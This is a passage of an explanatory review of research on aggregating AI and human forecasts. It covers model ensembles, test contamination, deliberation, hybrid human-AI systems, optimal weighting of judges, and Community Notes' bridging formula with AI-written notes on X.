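These effects are small. A gain of 1.7 points is like giving the actual outcome a probability of just under 71% every time instead of 70%. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and they picked the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates the winner's score. Because they allowed at most three forecasts per model, they also never scored a team of five copies of the same model. As the researchers say, the ranking of the models' contributions is more believable than the exact figures.

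Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models can replace a stronger one, which may be expensive or unavailable. They used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, in 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered the same 1,000 or more questions. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and tried every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. Two of their rules for combining forecasts use a weighted sum, one of the two models' forecasts and the other of their log-odds. They learned the weights from half of the questions, and the scores below come from the other half.

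| Rule for combining a pair | At least as good as the group's best model | At least as good as both members of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% of pairs | 95.7% of pairs |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 6.2% | 65.7% |

With learned weights on probabilities, 11 of the 16 groups contained at least one pair that matched or beat the best model. This result isn't directly comparable with the 28.1%, because the researchers found these pairs by looking at the test results, and an organisation has to choose its pair before the questions resolve. The random split may also have put related parts of the same question in both halves, which would make the learned weights perform better in the test than on new questions.

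Learning the weights still seems worthwhile, since it raised the share of successful pairs from 6.2% to 28.1%. Part of the reason may be that the weights need not add up to one, so the rule can lower forecasts that tend to be too high, but Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating individual models could not generally account for the improvement. Larger teams added little, as the number of groups with a successful team was 11 for teams of two, 12 for teams of three, and 11 for teams of four and of five.

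### Answers the models have already seen

A model tested on resolved questions may have learned the answers in training. This contamination can distort comparisons between crowds as well as between models.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured how much models benefit from already knowing the answers by giving 254 Manifold questions to 15 models without web search. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff, but on only 44% of the later ones. On the main set of 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than that of ten commercial models. The difference was only 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, so much of the commercial models' apparent advantage had come from knowing the answers.

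The clean questions were also a harsh test of simple aggregation:

| Method | Brier score on 94 clean questions |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Simple average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The neural network and the logistic regression were trained on older questions to weight the models. Douven found that the regression gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were more independent of the other models' errors (a correlation of 0.48). The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy (−0.08). This fits Mantic's results, but with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

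The size of the improvement is also misleading. The regression beat the simple average by 0.072, but always answering 50% would have beaten that average by 0.063, so most of the gain could come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The regression was still better at telling statements that came true from those that did not. Given one of each, it assigned the true one a higher probability 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average. Models that can search for news would probably do much better, so the results are better evidence of the danger of testing crowds on old questions than of what current bots can do.

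### Copies, prompts and personas

The cheapest way to enlarge a team of AI forecasters is to run one model many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to determine. The answers are not forecasts, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones, but the many repeated answers let researchers separate the error common to all runs of a model from the random variation between runs.

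Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two runs of the same model and 0.59 between runs of different models. By the effective-number formula, thirty runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty different models with a correlation of 0.59 would be equivalent to about 1.65. Teams of thirty copies reduced the error of a single run by a median of 1.7%. Independent runs that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74–79%. Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of the model's usual answer, but that answer is often wrong. For example, all 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, although this explained only about a sixth of the shared error.

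Making the answers more random does not solve the problem. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the weights of people and objects from photographs. Varying the temperature again brought no significant benefit, but combining one answer from each model did. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

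Giving each copy different instructions is a little more promising. It improved the teams' estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, but the improvement was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Assigning personas is similar. Telling one copy to answer as an economist and another as a historian may change which considerations each mentions, but both still rely on the same training.

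Varied prompts can also make a team look more diverse without making it more accurate. Suppose all runs of a model share an error with variance 0.9, and each run adds independent random error with variance 0.1. The correlation between the runs' errors is then 0.9, and ten runs are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. If unusual prompts raise the variance of the random error to 1.0, the correlation falls to 0.47 and the effective number of runs rises to 1.9. But the error variance of the ten-run average also rises, from 0.91 to 1.00, because the extra disagreement is only noise. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credit a method with reducing the shared error only if that error falls and the team's answers improve.

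Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of those same models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of its best model. Mixing models may therefore add little if an operator already knows which one is best, but it gives some protection against a bad choice if they don't.

### Letting models discuss a question

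Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether discussion helps, using 202 yes-or-no questions from the tournament that Mantic also used. In each group, three models first made separate forecasts. Each model then received all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised its own. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one of them. The researchers scored each group's median forecast before and after the revision using log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

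| Group | Background information | Change in log loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | The same for all | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | A different part for each | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | The same for all | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | A different part for each | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Discussion helped the mixed groups slightly. A fall of 0.020 is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 71.4%. Only one of the four results passes the usual 5% threshold, and it would fail the 1.25% threshold that a simple correction for four tests requires. However, the copies also got a second attempt at each question but did not improve, so a second attempt alone probably doesn't explain the mixed groups' gain.

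Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same when copies of a model debated Fermi questions. Debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Accuracy improved slightly, but no more than when copies revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The agreement that copies reach through debate is therefore almost no evidence that they are right.

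Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each model began with different information, because the group could then pool it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three forecasting models, provided this information by summarising comments from Metaculus forecasters in three parts. Discussion helped the mixed groups by about the same amount whether each model received one part or all three. But the summaries had not significantly improved the models' first forecasts, so there may have been little useful information to pool. A better test would first check that search results improve individual forecasts, then give the members of one team results from different sources and the members of another team identical results.

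## Combining human and AI forecasts

Groups of AI forecasters soon stop improving as they grow because their members make the same mistakes. People use different evidence and reason differently, so adding them to the group might cancel some of those mistakes. Researchers have tried three arrangements. In the simplest, an AI system advises a person, who then makes the forecast. In the second, people and AI systems make separate forecasts, which a formula combines. In the third, people and AI systems discuss a question before the group settles on an answer.

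A hybrid group can forecast better than unaided people and still do worse than the AI alone, in which case the people are making the forecast worse. Some experiments have no AI-only baseline, so some of the most encouraging results don't show whether the people were needed.

### AI as an adviser

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested GPT-4-era assistants with 991 people recruited online. Each person answered six forecasting questions and could consult a chat assistant throughout. One assistant had a prompt based on the habits of superforecasters, such as breaking a problem into smaller ones. Another had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. People with either stronger assistant were 24–28% more accurate than the control group.

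Surprisingly, even an assistant designed to give bad advice helped. The participants' own answers may have been poor enough that even a flawed number improved them. One question with extreme answers also distorted the results. Without it, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, which suggests that the quality of the advice mattered. But the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data, and with only six questions, removing any one of them can change the result substantially.

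The researchers had expected shared advice to make people's forecasts more alike and so make the group less accurate. Their data did not consistently support this, but the risk is real. If everyone moves halfway towards the same AI forecast, half of that forecast's error enters the group average, however many people take part. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) similarly warns that careless use of AI advice can undermine the benefits of human diversity.

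The experiment compared people who had different assistants, so it cannot show whether they did better than the assistants would have alone. A smaller experiment in Berkeley, California, made that comparison with newer models. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 adults into 26 three-person teams. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen could use one of four language models, ranging from a small open model to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions drawn from 30 live Polymarket contracts, and each member then entered their own forecast. Ming later grouped the participants who had AI by how they had used it.

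| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than the people without it but far worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess scored worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model had a better average than any of the four models but a slightly worse one than the market, although Ming, who emphasises this group, says that they matched or exceeded the market.

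Nine people are too few to support much of a conclusion, especially as teammates discussed the same questions, so their results were not independent. The nine also scored much higher than the other AI users on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well however they used the model. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching others to work this way would help.

The data also have some oddities. People who supposedly adopted the model's answer had about twice the models' average error, so they must have departed from its answers quite often. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, but the score is a squared error and can't be negative, which suggests a mistake in processing the data. Ming presents the work as a pilot and is preparing a larger, preregistered replication.

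A further 30 people worked with a model that withheld its answers and asked questions instead. The share who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%. But people who might otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users also rated their satisfaction with the model at only 1 or 2 out of 10. Withholding answers may encourage some people to think harder, but it deprives the others of a good forecast.

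### Pooling separate forecasts

IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, later ran a competition for hybrid forecasting systems. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, SAGE. Its main trial ran from April to November 2019, before today's language models. The machine forecasts came mostly from statistical models that extended past trends in figures such as oil prices. In the trial, 547 participants used SAGE and 538 used a control platform without machine forecasts. Both groups forecast the same 398 questions.

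SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065 on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, about 10% better than the control platform's best combined forecast, which scored 0.3398. Machine forecasts contributed little of this improvement. SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. When Benjamin and colleagues retraced the calculation, applying SAGE's formula to the control group's forecasts alone produced 31% of the improvement. Adding forecasts from SAGE's own participants brought this to 97%, and the machine forecasts supplied the last 3%.

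Many participants could see a machine forecast before making their own, so the pool of human forecasts already reflected some machine influence. On questions covered by SAGE's strongest model, combined forecasts from people who could see machine forecasts scored 6% better than those from people who could not. Adding machine forecasts to the pool improved scores by another 2–3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself.

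Showing people an AI forecast and then pooling it with theirs counts the AI forecast twice. Suppose a person would say 60% on their own and the AI forecast is 80%. If the person moves halfway to the AI forecast, they say 70%, and an equal-weight average of the two is 75%. The AI forecast therefore gets three-quarters of the weight instead of half.

Among individuals who saw the machine forecasts, only the more skilled outperformed the control group. Tools for adjusting the statistical models did not help further, partly because people rarely used them. People may need skill to recognise when a statistical forecast leaves something out.

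SAGE's formula gave a machine forecast the weight of eight average people on questions with a clear data series, and of four on other questions. On a data question, the machine had half the total weight if eight people took part and a tenth if 72 did. Machine forecasts are useful when a platform has many questions and few forecasters. In simulations that removed people at random, they prevented much of the loss in the combined forecast's accuracy. The researchers also found that dropping the weakest forecasters and limiting the number of people on popular questions would have cut the number of human forecasts by 62% and improved the simple average's Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375.

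Language models can also improve existing forecasts, even ones more accurate than their own. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) collected 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or, in about a tenth of cases, a statistical model. Four open language models answered the questions without searching for news or seeing the existing forecast. After recalibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Yet combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using a formula fitted to earlier questions, improved the Brier score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%), from about 0.076 to 0.073.

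The models made larger corrections where fewer people had traded or forecast. They also improved the existing forecast about twice as much when they weren't shown it. One weakness is that the models answered after the events had happened. The researchers required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out every leak.

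Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found the opposite in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* when they added a human expert to a strong model. They chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise the most. About twenty language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries. The models and managers compared projects two at a time, and each investor ranked all 30.

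| Ranking | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Combined judgement of the managers | 0.19 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Best investor and best model together | 0.67 |
| Two strong models together | 0.77 |

Adding the best investor made the best model's ranking worse, lowering its score from 0.74 to 0.67. This fall may be chance, because there were only 30 projects and even the much larger gap between the investor and the model was not quite significant (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified the best model only after the projects had closed. The models' order was only moderately similar in a second sample of projects (a correlation of 0.54), so someone choosing a model in advance might well have picked a weaker one.

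The managers did better by another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. The managers' mistakes were mostly in ordering the less successful projects, which matters little to someone choosing a few investments. Whether people can add anything can therefore depend on which errors matter for the decision.

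### When a weaker forecaster helps

A rule for combining two judges explains how a weaker model can improve a market forecast while a weaker human makes a strong model worse. Suppose that both judges' errors average zero. The better judge's errors have a standard deviation of s₁, the weaker judge's have a standard deviation of s₂, and the correlation between them is r. If the weaker judge has weight w and the better one has weight 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

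(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w* = s₁(s₁ − rs₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

The bottom of the fraction is the variance of the difference between the two judges, which is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The sign of w* therefore depends on s₁ − rs₂, and the weaker judge deserves a positive weight only if

r < s₁/s₂

Tiwari and colleagues derive a formula for the best weight, building on work by Bates and Granger (1969), that leads to the same rule.

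If the better judge has a typical error of 10 percentage points and the weaker one has 15, the limit for r is 10/15, or 0.67. The table shows the typical error of the combined forecast for one correlation below that limit and one above it.

| Weight on the weaker judge | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −24% | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 23% | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 10.2 | 11.9 |

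When r is 0.3, the best weight for the weaker judge is 23%, which reduces the typical error from 10 points to 9.3. When r is 0.8, any positive weight makes the forecast worse, and the best weight is about −24%, which moves the forecast away from the weaker judge. This can work because the weaker judge tends to make the same mistakes as the better one, only larger, so the difference between them shows which way the better judge is probably wrong. An operator would need a long record to trust a negative weight, and leaving the weaker judge out is safer.

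The first column also shows why a simple average can make a forecast worse even when the weaker judge's forecast is useful. As w rises from zero, the error falls until w reaches the best weight, then rises at the same rate. The combined forecast therefore beats the stronger judge alone only while w is below twice the best weight, or about 47% here. An equal split is just over that limit, so it does worse than the stronger judge alone. Equal weights would help with these two judges only if r were below 0.25, although the best weight for the weaker judge is above zero for any r below 0.67.

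The rule fits the results for market forecasts. A Brier score 25% higher means errors about 1.12 times as large, so Tiwari and colleagues' best model should have received a positive weight as long as the correlation between its errors and those of the existing forecasts was below about 0.89. This assumes that neither set of forecasts is consistently biased. Unpredictable events raise the measured correlation, as they did for Spiro's models, but they also move s₁/s₂ closer to 1, so the test remains valid.

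SAGE also had favourable conditions for combining forecasts. Its machine and human forecasts were about equally accurate overall, but they did well on different questions, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3. When two judges are equally accurate, weighting them equally is best, and it helps whenever their errors are not perfectly correlated. SAGE may have gained so little at the final step because its participants had already used the machine forecasts.

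The Kickstarter result involves rankings, so the rule takes a different form. Adding the investor helps only if the investor's correlation with the outcome (0.45) is greater than the model's (0.74) multiplied by the correlation between their rankings. Csaszar and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models. If the combined ranking was close to an equal-weight average, its score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 for this pair. Multiplying 0.74 by 0.58 gives 0.43, so the investor's best weight was barely above zero, far below an equal share. An investor with the same accuracy whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.2 with the model's would have raised the average's score to about 0.77. The same principle applies to teams of AI systems. Aitchison and colleagues found that these teams gain most from members that are both accurate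 and different.

An organisation has to estimate s₁, s₂ and r from its own resolved questions, and small samples can give misleading weights. Tiwari and colleagues therefore start with weights learned from all sources and gradually shift to weights specific to each source. After 50 resolved questions from a source, the two sets of weights count equally. Their formula leaves the existing forecast unchanged until at least 150 questions have been resolved overall.

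Combining forecasting methods can fail to improve accuracy even when no people are involved. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. Organisations should therefore add a new component, human or AI, only if there is evidence that it improves the forecast they already have.

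### Deliberating together

There is less evidence about people and AI systems that discuss a question as members of one group. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied panels of judges, either people or language models, deciding which of two statements about an obscure scientific or technical topic was true. The judges gave an initial answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. In most panels they then voted or held a discussion. The task was not forecasting, but it was a similar test of combining judgements, and the correct answers were known.

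The human experiments had 507 participants in all. The researchers balanced the panels so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic, which is why many groups started near 50%. They gave the AI judges true or false beliefs through instructions.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who discussed the question | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
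| People whose votes counted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| One person with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, forced to agree | – | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven AI judges from a mix of models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Reading the debate helped people, but discussing it afterwards did not. The confidence-weighted vote had the highest accuracy, and its improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The researchers calculated the votes from answers in other parts of the study, so its result is not separate evidence that debates help. The table also compares different units, because the rows for the confidence-weighted vote and the panels forced to agree count one answer per group, while the other rows count individual answers.

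The mixed panels gained about three percentage points from discussion, which was not significant. The percentages are consistent with 105 participants, which would make the gain three more correct answers. The design made it hard for the AI members to help. In each panel, one AI system had to argue for the true statement and the other for the false one, so the person heard assigned arguments rather than the systems' own opinions. When Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two systems, judged the statements with no instructions about what to believe, it was right 85% of the time before reading any debate. Asking it for its answer would probably have helped people more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mixed groups in which every member tries to be right.

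When panels of identical AI models held discussions, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right, and forcing them to agree significantly reduced accuracy. Discussion significantly improved the mixed panels of seven. This fits Schneider and Schramm's finding that discussion helped groups of different models but not groups of copies of one model. Carro and colleagues cite Abels and Lenaerts (2025), among others, for the view that crowds need diversity to be wise. If that explains the result, people could be useful on a panel because they think differently from the models, but the study did not test this directly.

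AI can also organise a human discussion without making any forecasts. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Hyperchat AI on basketball games. Groups of 25 to 30 fans split into text chats of four or five people. An AI agent in each chat passed on arguments from the other chats, choosing ones that its members had not heard and that challenged their current view. After five minutes, the system estimated from the conversation which team each person favoured and how strongly, and combined these estimates into a group pick. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which sells the system.

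The groups picked winners against the points spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make each game roughly an even bet. They were right in 31 of 50 games, or 62%, compared with an average of 52% for individual participants. The 95% interval for the groups' accuracy is about 48% to 74%, so they may have done no better than chance. The researchers left out six games in which the group was nearly evenly split.

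Their strongest claim is an accuracy of 68%, but this figure excludes the 12 games with the least conversation. It is not clear that they chose this cut-off before seeing the results, and dropping a quarter of the games can easily make a lucky record statistically significant. They then compare the 68% with Polymarket's 54.8%, which appears to cover all the games rather than the same selection.

Comparing the discussions with a simple vote would be more useful. Each participant made a personal prediction before the discussion, so the researchers could have checked whether the majority had already picked the same team, but they do not report this. Without that check, readers cannot separate the benefit of combining 25 opinions from any benefit of the AI agents.

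### What people still add

People are most likely to improve a good AI forecast when they know something the AI does not. The Kickstarter experiment removed this advantage by giving everyone the same summary, whereas a real investor might have met the founders or tested the product. Csaszar and colleagues expect companies with access to similar models to compete more on the private data they can provide to them. An employee who knows that a project's lead engineer is about to resign could lower their own forecast, but it may be better to tell the AI system, which can then work out the consequences. If the fact is too sensitive to share, the organisation can pool the forecasts and give the employee's more weight on that question.

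People also need to check that the question is the right one. A bot can give an accurate probability that a product will launch by June when the manager needs to know whether it will work by June. Someone who understands the decision can spot this before forecasting begins, and can notice when the resolution criteria allow an outcome that nobody intended. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that in settings like theirs, people contribute most by framing questions and gathering information beforehand, and by acting on the forecast afterwards. They did not measure the value of this work, none of which requires a person to adjust the AI's probability.

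The remaining task is to catch gross errors. De Neufville, in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), notes that AI forecasters cannot open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. SAGE's statistical models also occasionally made extreme and badly wrong forecasts because of faulty data. Towards the end of the trial, the SAGE team built a program to flag machine forecasts that were clearly worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Given one such forecast and one acceptable one, it could pick out the bad one about 69% of the time, so human reviewers would still have many errors to find.

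However, the reviewer has to leave sound forecasts alone. Suppose a bot misreads one question in 50 and gives a 97% chance to something that does not happen, for a Brier score of 0.94. A reviewer who notices the mistake and changes the forecast to 50% reduces that score to 0.25, which improves the average over all 50 questions by 0.014. If the reviewer also adjusts the other 49 forecasts and worsens their scores by an average of 0.014, this cancels the gain. A reviewer should therefore change a forecast only after finding a specific fault, such as a misread date or a missing source, and not just because the number seems wrong.

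## Community Notes: human raters and AI writers

On Community Notes, both people and AI systems can write notes on X posts, but only people can rate them. A formula uses those ratings to determine which notes everyone sees. Unlike a forecast, a note has no later outcome that shows whether it was right, so X and most researchers judge notes by whether raters approved of them.

### From draft to display

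X, then called Twitter, began the programme in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. The pilot displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of raters' past behaviour, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A large group of like-minded users could therefore outvote everyone else. X later replaced the count with bridging. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched or tested similar programmes. Meta's version uses the same open-source algorithm, as de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) note in *The trust-consensus paradox*.

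A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note correcting it, usually with a link to a source. New contributors can only rate notes until they earn the ability to write them by rating well. Other contributors mark the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can add reasons, such as good sources or biased language. X's software then labels the note helpful, not helpful or in need of more ratings. Only notes labelled helpful appear under the post for everyone.

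A note needs about ten ratings to be labelled helpful and about five to be labelled not helpful, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Half of the notes that get either label get it within about six hours, but a tenth take nearly two days, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. A displayed note has to keep its score as more ratings come in, or X takes it down.

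### The bridging formula

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring model:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The software estimates all of these numbers from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. Raters who usually like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers, and raters who usually disagree get numbers with opposite signs. If a note is popular with only one side, the last term accounts for most of its popularity. The helpfulness term measures the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

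Suppose eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1, and that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If we set the overall mean to zero and ignore leniency for simplicity, a note with helpfulness h and viewpoint v has a predicted average rating of h + v among the eight and h − v among the two. All of the eight and neither of the two rate note A helpful, so h + v = 1 and h − v = 0, which makes h 0.5. Six of the eight and one of the two rate note B helpful, so h + v = 0.75 and h − v = 0.5, which makes h 0.625.

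| | Larger side | Smaller side | Raw approval | Helpfulness | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 70% | 0.625 | 0.125 |

A simple vote would rank A first, but bridging ranks B first. Helpfulness in this example is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so the two raters on the smaller side count as much as the other eight together. A's score would stay at 0.5 no matter how many more supporters it gained on the larger side. The drawback is that the score can depend heavily on very few people. If the one rater on the smaller side who liked B had rejected it, B's helpfulness would have been 0.375, and A would have ranked higher.

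X's software reduces this problem with regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero when there is little data. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) set out the effect in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. Subtract the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term from each rating, and call what is left the adjusted rating. With the other terms fixed, a note's helpfulness is

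sum of adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the adjusted ratings average 0.5 and λ is 2, a note with five ratings scores 0.36 and one with ten scores 0.42.

The usual threshold for display is 0.40, or 0.50 for notes whose critics keep giving the same reasons. Both values come from *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py*, a file in an undated copy of X's published code. X adjusts its rules often, so the current values may differ. The thresholds apply to scores measured from the overall mean, so they are not directly comparable with the scores in the example. The file, which belongs to one of several scoring models that X runs for different groups of users, also sets a minimum for net support from the side with fewer raters, at four ratings and 5%. Note B would fall short because its one approval and one rejection from that side cancel out.

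### What notes achieve, and how many never appear

Notes reduce a post's spread once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and others in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. They also cite research by Chuai and others, who found that notes roughly doubled the odds of an author deleting a misleading post.

Delay reduces much of this benefit. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total. If half happen before the note appears, it prevents 23%.

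Most proposed notes never appear. Fortune (2025) reported a study that put the share above 90%, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* lists 10.9% of proposed notes as visible. Some of the unseen notes are bad, but many lack ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of notes without a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings.

Other notes have plenty of ratings, but the approval comes mostly from one side. X's software can block such a note even if most of its raters liked it. This rule keeps partisan notes off the site, but it also blocks accurate notes that one side dislikes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the rule leaves too many divisive posts without a correction. R Street's figures are consistent with that, since only 5.7% of human-written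 notes on politics were displayed, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes.

### AI writers join

In June 2025, Li and colleagues, a group of university researchers and X staff, proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rated them. They argued that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, not on who drafts them. They also suggested training the AI writers on past ratings. One model would predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a draft, and software would calculate the helpfulness score from those predictions. The writing model would then learn to write drafts that score higher.

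X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. To qualify, an AI account submits test notes, and X's software checks the latest 50 for working links, abuse, and whether they address the post's claims without giving opinions. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started this process and 32 had published a note for rating. X then limits how many notes each account can submit, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes

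An AI account with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit 500. On notes with enough ratings, human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, and the difference gives them a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI account with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

R Street examined 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of them, and their share rose from 0.2% in the first month to 12.7% in the last.

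| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of verdicts that were "helpful" | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Average ratings per note | 55 | 81 |
| Ratings per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

AI notes were more popular with raters, but the two groups of writers faced different conditions. X's quotas limit how many notes weak AI writers can submit, while the human average includes many people who write poor notes. AI writers also choose from posts that users have flagged, which are more likely to need a note. R Street did not adjust for either difference. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Miller and colleagues cite a field test by Li and Bakker in which an AI writer beat the human average after the researchers adjusted for how many ratings each note received.

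Raters who disliked a note were about 12 percentage points less likely to call it biased or argumentative if an AI had written it. They were more likely to say that the post didn't need a note (50.6% of negative ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes). One AI note, for example, gave the precise source of a viral clip that was obviously entertainment. AI notes did comparatively well on divisive subjects, and 15.8% of those about politics were displayed, nearly three times the rate for human notes.

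### X's own writer

By May 2026, AI accounts were writing most of the notes that users saw. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of the month. A tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows the AI share peaking at 58.8% on May 5, though its count includes notes that people helped an AI revise.

The most productive writer is X's Community Writer, a program described by Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those labelled helpful, while using 22% of contributors' ratings.

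The program first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of SpaceXAI's Grok model then research each post and write up to three drafts each, and the program keeps the best one from each version. Other models try to predict whether raters will like the draft, compare it with recent failures and check screenshots of its sources. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. X trained one of the Grok versions on data on which notes people had found helpful, much as Li and colleagues had proposed.

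Deleting a note saves raters' time, but it also makes the program's record look better, because a deleted note can't be labeled "not helpful". Deleted notes still count in the hit rate that sets the program's quota.

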